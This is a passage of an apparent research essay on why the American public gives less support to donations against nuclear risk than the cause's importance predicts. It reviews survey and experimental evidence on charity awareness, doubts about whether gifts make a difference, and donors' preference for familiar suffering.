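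Most of the 60 percent who kept to less effective charities were following their own judgement. Only 8 percent of the informed group named a highly effective charity as the best and then chose to give elsewhere. About half named a less effective charity in answer to both questions, so they had either not believed the information or not taken it in. People who gave to less effective charities also reported a stronger emotional attachment to their choice, which may have made them slower to believe that another charity was better.

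The experiments are good evidence that ignorance affects which charity people choose, but only indirect evidence about the nuclear gap. Participants allocated imaginary money that they could not keep, so they chose where a gift went but never had to decide whether a cause deserved one. They were also told that certain charities worked well, not just that those charities existed.

An experiment in the second wave of Pulse addresses the question more directly, although it concerned farmed animals. Rethink Priorities' *Should farmed animal donation appeals de-emphasize diet change?* reports that about a third of respondents read that even small donations to the best animal charities help to free hens from cages and win legal protections. Another third read a similar message with the reassurance that they need not change their diet, and the rest read neither. Both messages raised the perceived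 impact of donating by about 0.7 points on a 10-point scale, but interest in donating rose only very slightly. There was also no reliable increase in the share who asked for more information, though Rethink Priorities does not put much weight on this result because tired respondents may have taken the offer for spam.

### Obscure charities and approval

Respondents did not need to know of any charity to answer the Pulse question on support, because people can approve of others' donations to a cause without knowing where the money would go. Most people would probably approve of donations to research on a rare disease even if they had never heard of the disease or of a charity for it. Not knowing where to give is therefore a more obvious reason for not donating than for being lukewarm about other people's donations.

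Farmed animal charities raise a further difficulty for this view. They are not well known either, yet support for donations to them is, if anything, slightly higher than the cause's importance rating would suggest. In a 2022 Edge Hill University survey, apparently of British respondents, between 4 and 18 percent had heard of Mercy for Animals, which campaigns against factory farming. In the first wave of Pulse, a surprising number of Americans claimed to know The Humane League, another farmed animal charity, but the researchers thought many had confused it with the Humane Society or a local shelter. Few people give to such groups. Faunalytics' *The People Who Support Animal Causes* reports that 12 percent of donors to animal causes had given to farmed animal charities, compared with 82 percent for pet charities.

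Farmed animals are an imperfect comparison because PETA, which campaigns for them, is famous. More than 80 percent of Edge Hill University's respondents had heard of it, and people may also think of farmed animal charities as an extension of the animal shelters they know. Pandemic preparedness, AI risk and existential risk have no charity as famous as PETA. It seems unlikely that many Americans could name a charity for any of the three, yet donation support for these causes roughly matches their importance ratings. If ignorance of charities lowered support, there should be a gap between the two for these causes as well.

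A defender of the awareness explanation could reply that it doesn't depend on whether people know the names of charities. Perhaps people judge a cause by whether they can picture a donation working. They can easily imagine money for cancer research paying for a laboratory, or money for farmed animals getting a hen out of a cage. "Nuclear weapons" brings to mind missiles, presidents and generals, and someone who has never heard of unofficial diplomacy between retired officials may have no idea what a donation could buy. That person would choose an answer near the middle of the scale because nothing comes to mind, not because they oppose nuclear charities or think they fail.

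This version fits farmed animals much better, and it explains how knowledge could affect approval as well as giving. It fits AI risk less well, since most people would presumably find it just as hard to say what a donation buys there. They may assume that it pays for research, which is roughly right and easy to picture, whereas few would think of research as the way to prevent a nuclear war. This is a plausible guess, but one made after seeing the results. For now, not knowing any charities seems a good explanation for why households give little to reduce nuclear risk, but it is doubtful whether it also explains why they rate such giving so low.

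### An experiment on awareness alone

Rethink Priorities could test this explanation by repeating its support question with respondents randomly split into two halves. One half would see the usual description of nuclear weapons as a cause. The other half would also see two sentences naming a real charity and describing its work, for instance that Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund pays for private meetings between experts from rival nuclear powers. The added sentences should make no claim about results. The farmed animal messages included the phrase "major victories", so it is unclear whether they worked by informing people or by persuading them that donations succeed.

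If lack of awareness accounts for the whole gap, support in the informed half should rise from about 1.1 to about 1.9, the level that the importance rating would predict. If the support group were as large as in the second wave, each half would have about 1,400 people. The margin of error on the difference would be at most about 0.2 points, so the survey could detect an effect that closed only a third of the gap.

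Naming a respectable charity might raise support for any cause, so the informed half should also read about a charity for a cause without a gap, such as pandemic preparedness. The results would favour the awareness explanation only if support rose more for nuclear weapons than for that cause. A third group could read about the diplomatic meetings without the fund's name, to test whether people need to know of a charity or only to be able to picture its work.

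Respondents should then say how likely they think a gift to such work is to make a difference. If support stays near 1.1 and most of the informed half say a difference is unlikely, people's difficulty is with the donation itself, and the wording of the 2024 report was more accurate.

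## The view that people doubt private gifts can help

In 2024, Rethink Priorities thought that a lack of perceived efficacy, the belief that a gift would make a difference to the problem, might explain the gap in support for nuclear charities. People can lack this belief even if they know exactly what a nuclear charity does.

People may doubt that private gifts can help because they think that nobody can solve the problem, that their own gift is too small to matter, or that the job belongs to governments or companies. Someone can hold all three beliefs at once, but a charity would need to answer each one differently, and some beliefs explain the Pulse results much better than others.

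### Grounds for doubt

Nuclear weapons can seem a hopeless cause because people have tried to get rid of them for 80 years. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, a review of psychological research by Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that nine countries still held about 12,300 warheads in 2025. Even the MacArthur Foundation, with its expert staff, saw no way to reach its ambitious nuclear goal, and a household with $50 to give might reasonably defer to that judgement. But the danger is not fixed, since the number of warheads fell rapidly towards the end of the Cold War.

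People might doubt that donations can reduce AI risk because a company that slows down to make its systems safer may lose customers to one that doesn't, and because nobody has shown how to control systems far more capable than people. But the technology is young and governments are still writing the rules for it, so someone who thinks the nuclear problem is too entrenched to change could believe that AI is still open to influence.

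A donor may also compare $100 with the billions of dollars that governments spend on nuclear forces, or that companies spend on building AI, and conclude that it would vanish. Yet $100 vanishes just as thoroughly in cancer research, which Americans warmly support. Part of the difference may be that some gifts divide neatly. Half the money for a food bank still buys half the meals, whereas half the money for a treaty campaign may buy no treaty at all. Cancer research is closer to the treaty than to the meals, however, so this doesn't explain its popularity. And since Pulse asked about other people's donations, the smallness of one's own gift is a poor explanation of the low ratings, though a good reason for not giving. (The temptation to leave the paying to others is a separate matter, since it can affect people who are sure that gifts work.)

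The belief that reducing the risk is someone else's job is easiest to defend for nuclear weapons, because states own all of them. Only a government can dismantle a warhead, sign an arms treaty or decide not to launch. Much of the relevant information is secret, and foreign leaders, whom American donors cannot vote for, make some of the decisions. A private citizen who cares about homelessness can at least pay for a bed, but there is no similarly small part of nuclear disarmament to fund.

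For AI, the same belief is more about who ought to pay. A few rich companies build the most capable systems. A donor could think that these companies should pay to make their systems safe, as a car maker pays for brakes, and that charity would only relieve them of that cost. Governments have a role because they can force companies to pay. A donor could object on these grounds without doubting that safety research works.

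### A sure benefit against a one-in-a-million chance

Whether it is reasonable to doubt a gift with a tiny chance of success depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a $100 gift to a clinic is certain to give one person an extra year of healthy life. The alternative is a $1 million project, funded by 10,000 gifts of $100, that has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a nuclear war. The war would kill a billion people, each losing an average of 40 years of life, for a total of 40 billion years.

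The expected benefit is the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. For the whole project, that is 40 billion years divided by a million, or 40,000 years. Each of the 10,000 gifts accounts for 4 of those years, so on average $100 does four times as much good in the project as in the clinic, even though the project will almost certainly achieve nothing. The two gifts would be equally good if the project's chance were one in four million.

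These figures are invented, and in practice no one can measure the chance. The result depends a good deal on what the donor believes the chance is.

| What the donor believes about the project | Average chance of preventing the war | Expected benefit of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is one in a million | 1 in a million | 4 years |
| The chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million | 3.7 in a million | 14.8 years |
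| There is a 90% probability that the project can't work, and otherwise the chance is 1 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 0.4 years |
| There is a 60% probability that it lowers the danger by 1 in a million and a 40% probability that it raises it by as much | 0.2 in a million | 0.8 years |

In the second row, uncertainty raises the project's expected benefit, because the optimistic guess adds far more to the average than the pessimistic one takes away. So a donor who cares only about expected benefit needs more than unknown odds to object to the project. They need reason to think it may well be useless or harmful, as in the last two rows, where the clinic has the higher expected benefit.

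Sceptics have a strong point here, because experience can hardly show whether a project has a tiny chance of success or none. If a thousand different projects each had a one-in-a-million chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 0.1 percent, so a thousand failures would be almost as likely as if none had any chance. Donors must therefore rely on someone else's estimate, often from a person who is raising money. A large enough imagined disaster can also make almost any project look worthwhile on paper, which is a reason to distrust the calculation when no one can check its inputs.

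Charities may have much better odds than one in a million. Some donors would refuse the gamble even if they knew the odds, because they want their money to help someone.

### What people did with real money

Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, tested choices of this kind with small sums of real money. They recruited 1,506 adults through an online panel, in proportions that matched the British population. The "sure-thing" charities provide deworming drugs, cash transfers or bednets, and will very probably deliver what they promise. The "probabilistic" charities have a small, hard-to-measure chance of achieving a large result. These were the Center for Health Security (epidemics), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (AI risk). The participants knew that Giving What We Can had recommended all six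 charities.

Each participant earned 75p by completing questionnaires. They then saw two randomly drawn charities, one sure-thing and one probabilistic, and could give any part of the money to one of them or keep it all. The researchers excluded 261 people who had failed more than one check of attention or understanding. About 36 percent of participants gave something. Of those, 84.7 percent chose the sure-thing charity and 15.3 percent the probabilistic one, so about one participant in 18 gave to a probabilistic charity.

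Seeing the two types side by side may have exaggerated the difference, so at the end of the experiment each participant saw only one charity, again chosen at random. They could give from a second sum of up to 98p that they had earned in betting games. Of those shown a sure-thing charity, 36.3 percent gave, compared with 22.8 percent of those shown a probabilistic one. Among those who gave, the average gifts were about 27p and 21p respectively. Per person asked, the probabilistic charities raised roughly half as much as the others, up from about a sixth as much in the first task. People were therefore much more willing to support probabilistic charities when they weren't shown alongside a sure-thing charity.

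Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes found that caution did not predict whether givers chose a probabilistic charity. They measured it with two games. In the first, players chose how many of 25 boxes to open, earning 2p for each but losing all their winnings if they opened the one that hid a bomb. About 84 percent opened fewer boxes than would have earned them the most on average. In the second, participants put a price on betting on an urn with a known mix of red and black balls and on one with an unknown mix, and 34 percent valued the unknown urn less. Numeracy, empathy, optimism and people's usual reasons for giving did not predict the type of charity either, with one exception. In the single-charity task, people who said they give purely to help others, and not to feel good themselves, were more likely than other people to support a probabilistic charity. Further analysis suggested that most of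 the other effects were close to zero, rather than real effects the study had failed to detect.

Beliefs about impact predicted choices much better. Donors who rated the probabilistic charity's impact higher tended to choose it (a correlation of 0.42), and those who thought highly of the sure-thing charity tended not to (−0.31). This fits the view that donors hold back because they doubt the charity, not because they are cautious by nature. But participants rated the charities after choosing, so some may have given ratings that justified their choice.

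All three sure-thing charities help poor people whose needs are easy to imagine, and that, rather than their better odds, could account for much of their lead. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes tried to rule this out by removing names and subjects from the descriptions for some participants, but too few of those participants gave anything for the result to be informative. A test of whether a short lesson on expected value changes people's choices was uninformative for the same reason.

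The experiments by Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow isolate the effect of risk better, since both the safe charity and the risky one saved lives. Their participants' choices also seem to have depended more on beliefs about effectiveness than on a dislike of risk. People were somewhat less willing to give to the risky charity than to call it more effective, but this reluctance was less than half as large as the reluctance to give to a foreign charity over a local one. Most people are apparently willing to give to a risky charity if they accept that it does more good, so the difficulty for nuclear and AI charities is convincing people that they do.

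### Fear without action in the 1980s

Psychologists studied a similar puzzle during the Cold War, when many Americans expected to die in a nuclear war but did nothing about it. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. In local surveys from the early 1980s, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, and 77 percent favoured a freeze on nuclear arms by both superpowers. Yet people seldom worried about nuclear war, and Fiske wrote that "most people do nothing", meaning that they did not write to politicians, sign petitions, or join or fund antinuclear groups.

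The few people who did act differed from others mainly in what they thought action could achieve. Fiske drew on a 1983 study by Tyler and McGraw of antinuclear activists and of survivalists, who build shelters and store food. Activists believed that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody would survive one, while survivalists believed that people could survive a war but not prevent it. Each group worked toward the outcome it thought possible. The ordinary citizen expected neither to prevent a war nor to survive it. Activists also held governments responsible for creating the danger, but they thought that citizens could and should make their leaders reduce it.

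In *People's reactions to nuclear war* (1987), Fiske again wrote that a sense of political efficacy and how often people think about the issue appear to distinguish those who act. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, from the University of Connecticut, reports a similar result. In its statistical model of the link between attitudes and behaviour, people's intentions to act depended directly on denial and on their sense of power over political events. In the same research, frightening people increased activism among women and reduced it among men.

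These studies don't prove that confidence comes before action. People who join a campaign may grow more confident from being around other members, and activists tended to have friends and relatives who approved of their activism. Activists also thought about nuclear war far more than other people did, so confidence alone doesn't explain why they acted. Many of the studies used students or small local samples.

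The American television broadcast of *The Day After* in November 1983 provided something closer to a test. Dozens of research teams measured the effects of the film, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. According to Fiske, people thought more about nuclear war for a few weeks and became gloomier about their chances of survival. Their sense that they could influence war and peace did not change, and the White House and Congress did not receive a flood of letters or calls. Some viewers did contact antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. Fear and attention without any new hope evidently led to little political action, although Fiske notes that single media events seldom lead to much anyway.

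Fiske also defended the people who did nothing. If they were right that one citizen's efforts would not matter, it was not irrational for them to get on with their lives, however terrible the prospect. The same reasoning applies in the third row of the table above, where the size of a disaster does not by itself justify a gift that probably can't affect it.

These findings are a better fit for people's failure to give than for their lukewarm approval of giving. The 77 percent who favoured a freeze felt powerless but still endorsed what others were campaigning for. Someone with the same outlook today might do nothing about nuclear weapons and still be glad that donors fund the work. For doubt to lower the Pulse rating, people must doubt that donors in general can help, not only that they themselves can.

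The evidence is also old, and few researchers have added to it. Kause and colleagues found only 256 suitable articles on people's responses to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War, many of them one-off studies. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, one researcher complains of having no reliable, tested questions on the subject. Perceived efficacy may have changed a good deal since people were thinking of Reagan and the Soviet Union.

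### Responsibility and trust in 2026

Polling from 2026 is more informative about AI. In its *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 3,846 US adults how far the government should regulate various industries. For AI, 56 percent wanted significant regulation and 34 percent wanted some. The headline figure of 90 percent slightly overstates support, since the only other option was "minimal regulation", but support was almost the same among Democrats and Republicans.

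People can want AI regulated without wanting the government to take charge. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43 percent chose the companies that develop it, 28 percent the government and 26 percent an independent body. Those who chose an independent body may be more open to donations than the roughly seven in ten who chose companies or the government, because a charity could fund or staff such a body.

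People can want an industry regulated and still support charity in the same field. In the same survey, the only industry that more people wanted regulated was pharmaceuticals, at 91 percent. Yet Americans support donations to cancer research, on which drug companies and the government both spend heavily, more than donations to almost anything else. They seem able to think that companies should pay, the government should supervise and donors should help as well.

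Verasight asked whether the benefits of nuclear weapons outweigh their harms, but not who should reduce the danger from them. Seventy-seven percent said the harms were greater and 23 percent said the benefits were. The 23 percent might take the nuclear danger seriously but believe that American weapons keep it in check and that disarmament charities would make things worse. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If everyone else supported nuclear donations at the expected level of 1.9, the 23 percent would have to average about −1.6 to bring the overall score down to 1.1. That would be strong hostility towards a cause that also includes keeping nuclear weapons from new countries. Milder opposition could still explain part of the gap.

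Another possibility is that people doubt the organisations. *Trust in Nonprofits and Philanthropy* (2026) reports an April survey of 3,000 US adults by Independent Sector, a coalition of American charities and foundations. The report counts a rating of 7 or more out of 9 as high trust.

| Trusted "to do what is right" | Share with high trust, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 56% |
| The military | 44% |
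| Philanthropy (foundations and rich donors) | 29% |
| Large businesses | 19% |
| Federal government | 17% |

General distrust of charities can't explain why people support one cause less than another. But much of the money for nuclear and AI work comes from foundations and billionaires, and people trust these donors about half as much as they trust nonprofits. Respondents who pictured such donors when answering the Pulse question may have been less approving, although most people probably know too little about who funds either field for this to have had much effect.

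The low figure for the federal government is harder to interpret. A person who thinks nuclear weapons are the government's job but does not trust it to do that job might welcome a charity that monitors it. They might also conclude, from the same distrust, that no amount of research or argument will make officials listen.

### Gifts that work through governments

Charities can reasonably answer the objection that only governments can act by saying that donations can pay for research and advocacy that influence governments. An official with the power to propose a treaty may have no time to work out how each side would check the other's compliance, but a donor can pay an expert to do this in advance. A gift therefore only needs to be large enough to affect the supply of such ideas, not to compete with a military budget. The 10,000 gifts of $100 in the worked example come to $1 million, about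 3 percent of the rough estimate of $30 million a year for the whole nuclear field.

AI charities can make a similar case. Technical research funded by donations may produce tests that regulators can require companies to run. A donor who thinks companies should pay for safety could therefore see a gift as a way to make them pay.

The answer has weaknesses. Other groups may fund opposing advocacy, and a government that changes course might have done so anyway, so donors rarely find out whether they helped. American advocacy also has little direct influence on Russia or North Korea, and meetings between unofficial experts only partly make up for that. Some foreign-policy scholars cited in Fiske's review argued that even public opinion as a whole rarely influences leaders on such questions. Advocates may not need public support, since they can persuade officials directly, but that won't reassure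 someone who thinks the government can't be influenced.

Many Americans seem to accept advocacy as part of charities' work. When Independent Sector asked which they would trust more, 20 percent chose a nonprofit that focuses on changing policies or infrastructure, 33 percent chose one that focuses on direct services, and 47 percent said they would trust both equally. Two-thirds would thus trust policy work at least as much as direct help. Respondents were more guarded about specific election and policy tasks, with 35 to 39 percent expressing high trust in nonprofits to carry them out. Trust in nonprofits to meet officials and to speak publicly on policy has risen since 2025.

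But trusting a charity to lobby honestly is different from expecting it to succeed, and these questions did not mention nuclear weapons or AI. The public may well understand that donations can help by funding lobbying in general, without seeing that this could work in these two cases.

### The comparison with pandemics and civil rights

Pandemic preparedness is a useful test of this view because it is also largely a task for governments, which track outbreaks, stockpile vaccines and decide when to close borders. If people withheld support from donations whenever they saw a problem as the government's job, pandemic preparedness should have a gap in Pulse like that of nuclear weapons, but it does not.

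The belief in government responsibility is even harder to reconcile with the results for civil rights. Civil rights tied with nuclear weapons in importance, and charities pursue them largely by trying to change what courts and legislatures do, yet Rethink Priorities did not find a comparable gap. The two causes are not perfectly matched, since civil rights groups can also help individual clients and point to famous victories. Still, Americans do not appear to object to donations merely because the money has to work through the state.

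A general doubt that charities can succeed also seems a weak explanation for the gap in Pulse. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes asked a separate group of 101 people to rate how likely each of their six charities was to succeed, from 0 to 10. The average was 4.3 for the epidemic charity, 4.2 for the AI charity, 4.1 for the nuclear charity and 7.4 for the bednet charity. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean very little in such a small sample, so people seem to have doubted all three probabilistic charities about equally. But only nuclear weapons have a gap in Pulse. The comparison is loose, since these people were reading about particular charities for a British study, and Americans responding to the words "nuclear weapons" may be much more pessimistic.

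Equal doubt could still produce a single gap if doubt limits how high support can go. People might not go much above lukewarm support for any cause where they think donations are unlikely to succeed, however important they consider it. This limit would barely affect AI risk and pandemic preparedness, because their importance ratings already imply fairly low support. It would greatly reduce support for donations against nuclear weapons, which their importance would otherwise raise to about 1.9. Civil rights would be unaffected if people think that civil rights charities can succeed.

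This version of the view fits the ratings, but it was easy to construct once they were known, and it works only if the ceiling is at about the level that support for AI risk donations would have reached anyway. Future surveys could test it. If Americans come to see AI risk as equal in importance to nuclear weapons but remain just as doubtful about what donations can achieve, support for giving to it should stay close to +1.1.

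## The view that donors favour familiar and visible suffering

People often give because something has moved them, and they are most likely to be moved by suffering they have seen or that has affected someone they know. So a person can know of a nuclear charity and believe that it works, yet feel little wish to support it. If such feelings also shape how people rate donations, they will give low ratings to donations against AI risk and nuclear weapons, however effective the charities are.

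### Causes without a patient

Many donors know someone who has had cancer. According to *Distance, awareness/consideration*, an online review of research on giving, this makes empathy easier because they do not have to imagine the suffering. The review gives this as one reason people in rich countries support cancer charities more than malaria charities. Hardly any American knows a victim of a nuclear explosion, and nobody knows a victim of an AI catastrophe. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) attribute the preference for nearby causes to evolution, arguing that altruistic feelings respond weakly to people who are far away or not yet born because those feelings evolved to help small groups cooperate.

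Charities that prevent disasters also cannot show donors whom they have helped. A hospital can introduce donors to a patient who recovered, but if a nuclear charity helps to prevent a war, neither the charity nor the people it saved will ever know. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, note how hard it is to raise money for prevention. By contrast, the public sent more than $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987.

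Dramatic events attract money in the same way. The online review cites figures from 2006 that put private donations at $1,839 for each person affected by Hurricane Katrina and $10 for each person diagnosed with AIDS. The comparison is crude, since taxes pay for much AIDS treatment, but other research also found that people give more to those who have suffered a loss. In an experiment by the psychologist Deborah Small, people shared more money with someone who had just lost some than with someone whose position had not changed. In a large charity mailing in India, describing a destitute person as formerly well off brought in 50 percent more donors than leaving out the person's past.

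People's indifference to lasting problems may not extend to the nuclear danger, which is 80 years old. When Small gave people only statistics about victims, the pattern reversed, and they felt more sympathy for those with long-standing problems. The future victims of a nuclear war can also be presented only as statistics.

### Charity as a matter of taste

People seem to think it is right to follow their feelings when they give. Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018), in *Impediments to effective altruism*, asked 126 people how far various decisions should depend on personal taste instead of objective measures. Choosing a charity scored 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, second only to buying art. This was about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.7) and well above choosing an investment (3.7) or a medical treatment (3.4).

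In another of their experiments, 401 people imagined either donating or investing $250 through a website that rated 18 options for effectiveness. Half of the investors picked the top-rated option, compared with 32 percent of the donors. The donors were not sceptical about the ratings and, if anything, considered charities easier to rate objectively than the investors considered stocks. People can accept that one charity does more good and still prefer another, so this explanation differs from doubt about whether gifts work.

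Pulse asked about other people's donations, and people also think others may give according to their personal attachments. Berman and his co-authors told 404 people about Mary, who was choosing between a charity that feeds children in Africa and one that trains homeless people in her own community. When they described Mary as attached to local causes, participants tended to say she should fund the training, even though they leaned towards thinking the African charity would do the most good.

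A person's role also affects how strongly they favour the more effective option. In a British experiment with 419 people, some imagined being a donor to a medical research centre and others imagined being its president. They could fund the arthritis, heart disease or cancer department, which an independent firm had rated at 92, 86 and 74 out of 100 for the benefit to patients. The presidents had about twice the odds of choosing a higher-rated department. Without the ratings, the two groups made similar choices. In a further study, funding the lowest-rated department lowered people's opinion of a president by 1.8 points out of 7, but lowered their opinion of a donor by only 0.7.

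This could explain the gap between how important people think a cause is and how much they support donating to it. The importance question in Pulse mentioned governments and companies, so it may have led people to answer as a president would, while the donation question led them to answer as a donor would. Someone could then rate nuclear weapons by the size of the problem and a charity by its appeal.

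The experiments are limited because they mostly used hypothetical choices and presented a charity's effectiveness abstractly, as a single score from an invented firm. People also paid more attention to effectiveness when the ratings differed more. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow point out in *The many obstacles to effective giving* that if preferences alone explained people's choices, informing people would not change those choices. It did in their own experiments, so preferences can be only part of the explanation.

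### One child or millions

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to a particular person than to a statistical group. In the best-known demonstration, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), students received $5 for filling out a survey and then saw a flyer for the charity Save the Children. One version described food shortages affecting millions of Africans. The other showed a girl named Rokia, and students who saw it gave more.

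The researchers also had some participants think about this tendency before giving. These participants gave less to the girl and no more to the millions, so the difference disappeared. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, quoted the researchers' conclusion that insight "seems to breed callousness".

Donors may favour a specific victim even without knowing the person's name or face. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes an experiment in which people were more generous when someone had already chosen the recipient than when the choice was still to come, although they knew nothing about the recipient in either case. This would put nuclear charities at a disadvantage, because nobody can say which people a war would kill.

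However, the effect has fared poorly in recent replications. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) found no support for the original result. They estimated the effect at zero, and the upper end of the confidence interval implied that identifying the victim explained only 0.3 percent of the variation in the outcome. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's related study with 2,003 Americans, and found that people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* also lists this replication as failed.

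Small still defended the effect in a November 2023 interview with Social Science Space (2023), saying showing a face tends to raise more money than citing a statistic. She may be right about some appeals, since the two failures concern particular materials and a real campaign can tell a longer, more moving story. But the failures are a good reason not to base an explanation of nuclear giving on this effect. Personal connection is a safer basis, because knowing a cancer patient for years is a much stronger experience than reading a flyer.

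### Insensitivity to the number of victims

AI and nuclear weapons could kill far more people than most problems that charities address. This should make donors more willing to fund work against them, unless donors are insensitive to the number of people at risk, a tendency Schubert and Caviola call scope neglect.

In an experiment described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Experiments in Giving* (2010), Swedish students were asked to give to Rokia, to a boy named Moussa, or to both. Those asked to help both gave less than those asked to help either one. People may also respond to proportions instead of totals. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to replicate a 1997 finding that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000.

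This evidence also has limits. According to *The puzzle and challenge*, another part of the online review, research on insensitivity to scale comes largely from small experiments outside charitable giving, and some of the findings may not be robust. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* notes that nearly all earlier studies of fading compassion used humanitarian causes, such as helping starving children. The results may therefore not carry over to arms control.

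Even if donors show scope neglect, it would only remove the advantage that nuclear and AI charities would otherwise get from the size of the disasters they try to prevent. It wouldn't give people a reason to prefer cancer research. A preference for saving a large proportion of those at risk could even help these charities, since preventing extinction would save everyone.

### How bad people think extinction would be

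The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the opposite, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills 100 percent. Most participants ranked these from best to worst in that order. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or the one between 80 and 100 percent dead. They counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

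Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third included a reminder that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. In the last, this future would be free of war, crime and sadness.

| Version | British public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
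| Sterility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. The increase for sterility among Americans could have been due to chance, but the other increases were too large for that. On the original question, the share was 37 percent among Oxford students and 86 percent in a small group of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

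Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on immediate deaths and tend to overlook the lost future. That would help explain why people do not treat AI risk as far more important than other causes, since the argument for giving it special priority often depends on the future that extinction would destroy. The finding does not show that people are indifferent to extinction, which 78 percent of Americans in a separate sample called bad. People may also value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small, long-lasting humanity to a larger one that ends sooner.

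A focus on immediate deaths should increase support for donations against nuclear weapons, because people who think this way would see a war that killed a billion people as terrible whether or not humanity recovered. The finding fits the high importance rating for nuclear weapons but makes the low support for donations harder to understand.

### Where extinction prevention ranks

When people have to choose between problems, they usually put those of everyday life first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight societal issues. Preventing human extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

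People's rankings of extinction varied widely around that average. Their standard deviation was 2.7, compared with 2.3 for ranks drawn at random from one to eight, so many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom. Car crashes came last, which fits poorly with the view that familiarity decides what people care about, since crashes are common and anyone can picture their victims.

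People's answers depend heavily on whether they have to compare. In a separate sample of 185 Americans, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. The median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but said it would have to be 30 percent for the risk to deserve top priority.

Two experiments tested whether reasoning about the stakes would change people's priorities. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half began by saying how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority. This made the larger stakes of extinction easier to see, and the median probability at which people would make preventing extinction the top priority fell from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But when they compared preventing extinction with healthcare,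 education and other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, their average preference was +0.6, compared with +0.5 in the other half, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, some participants took a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on calculating expected benefits. Their priorities averaged −0.7, the same as those of people who had not taken it, but the lesson lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 percent to 5 percent. The untaught groups in the two experiments differed much more from each other (+0.5 and −0.7) than either did from its taught counterpart, so the surrounding questions may matter more than the arguments.

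These results fit the idea that people do not set their priorities by calculating probabilities and stakes, but they don't show that feelings are responsible. Coleman and his co-authors suggest that people may simply think it more important to relieve present suffering, a moral position that someone could hold without strong emotion. Participants also rated governments as much more able to reduce the risk (5.8 out of 7) than nonprofits (3.9) or ordinary citizens (3.0), so doubts about whether private donations would help could also contribute to the results.

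### Dividing money between several dangers

Even people who want to prevent extinction can go wrong when they divide money between dangers. Suppose that humanity faces several independent dangers, and that p is the probability that a particular one destroys it. Humanity survives only if it escapes all of them, so the chance of survival is the product of (1 − p) over the risks:

Chance of survival = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

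In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how to divide a budget to maximise this product. They assumed that each dollar spent on a given danger adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it. The best division depends on the ratio of the present chance of surviving each danger to the amount the whole budget would add to that chance. Dangers with lower ratios should get more money.

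For example, suppose danger A has an 80 percent chance of destroying humanity and danger B has a 40 percent chance. Spending the whole budget on A would reduce A's probability by 20 percentage points, and spending it on B would reduce B's by 30.

| Use of the budget | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| All on A | 40% | 60% | 24% |
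| Half on each | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |
| All on B | 20% | 90% | 18% |

In this case the whole budget should go to A. Spending it all on A doubles the chance of surviving A, while spending it all on B multiplies the chance of surviving B by only 1.5, even though the money removes more of the danger from B. The ratio is 1 for A (20 divided by 20) and 2 for B (60 divided by 30).

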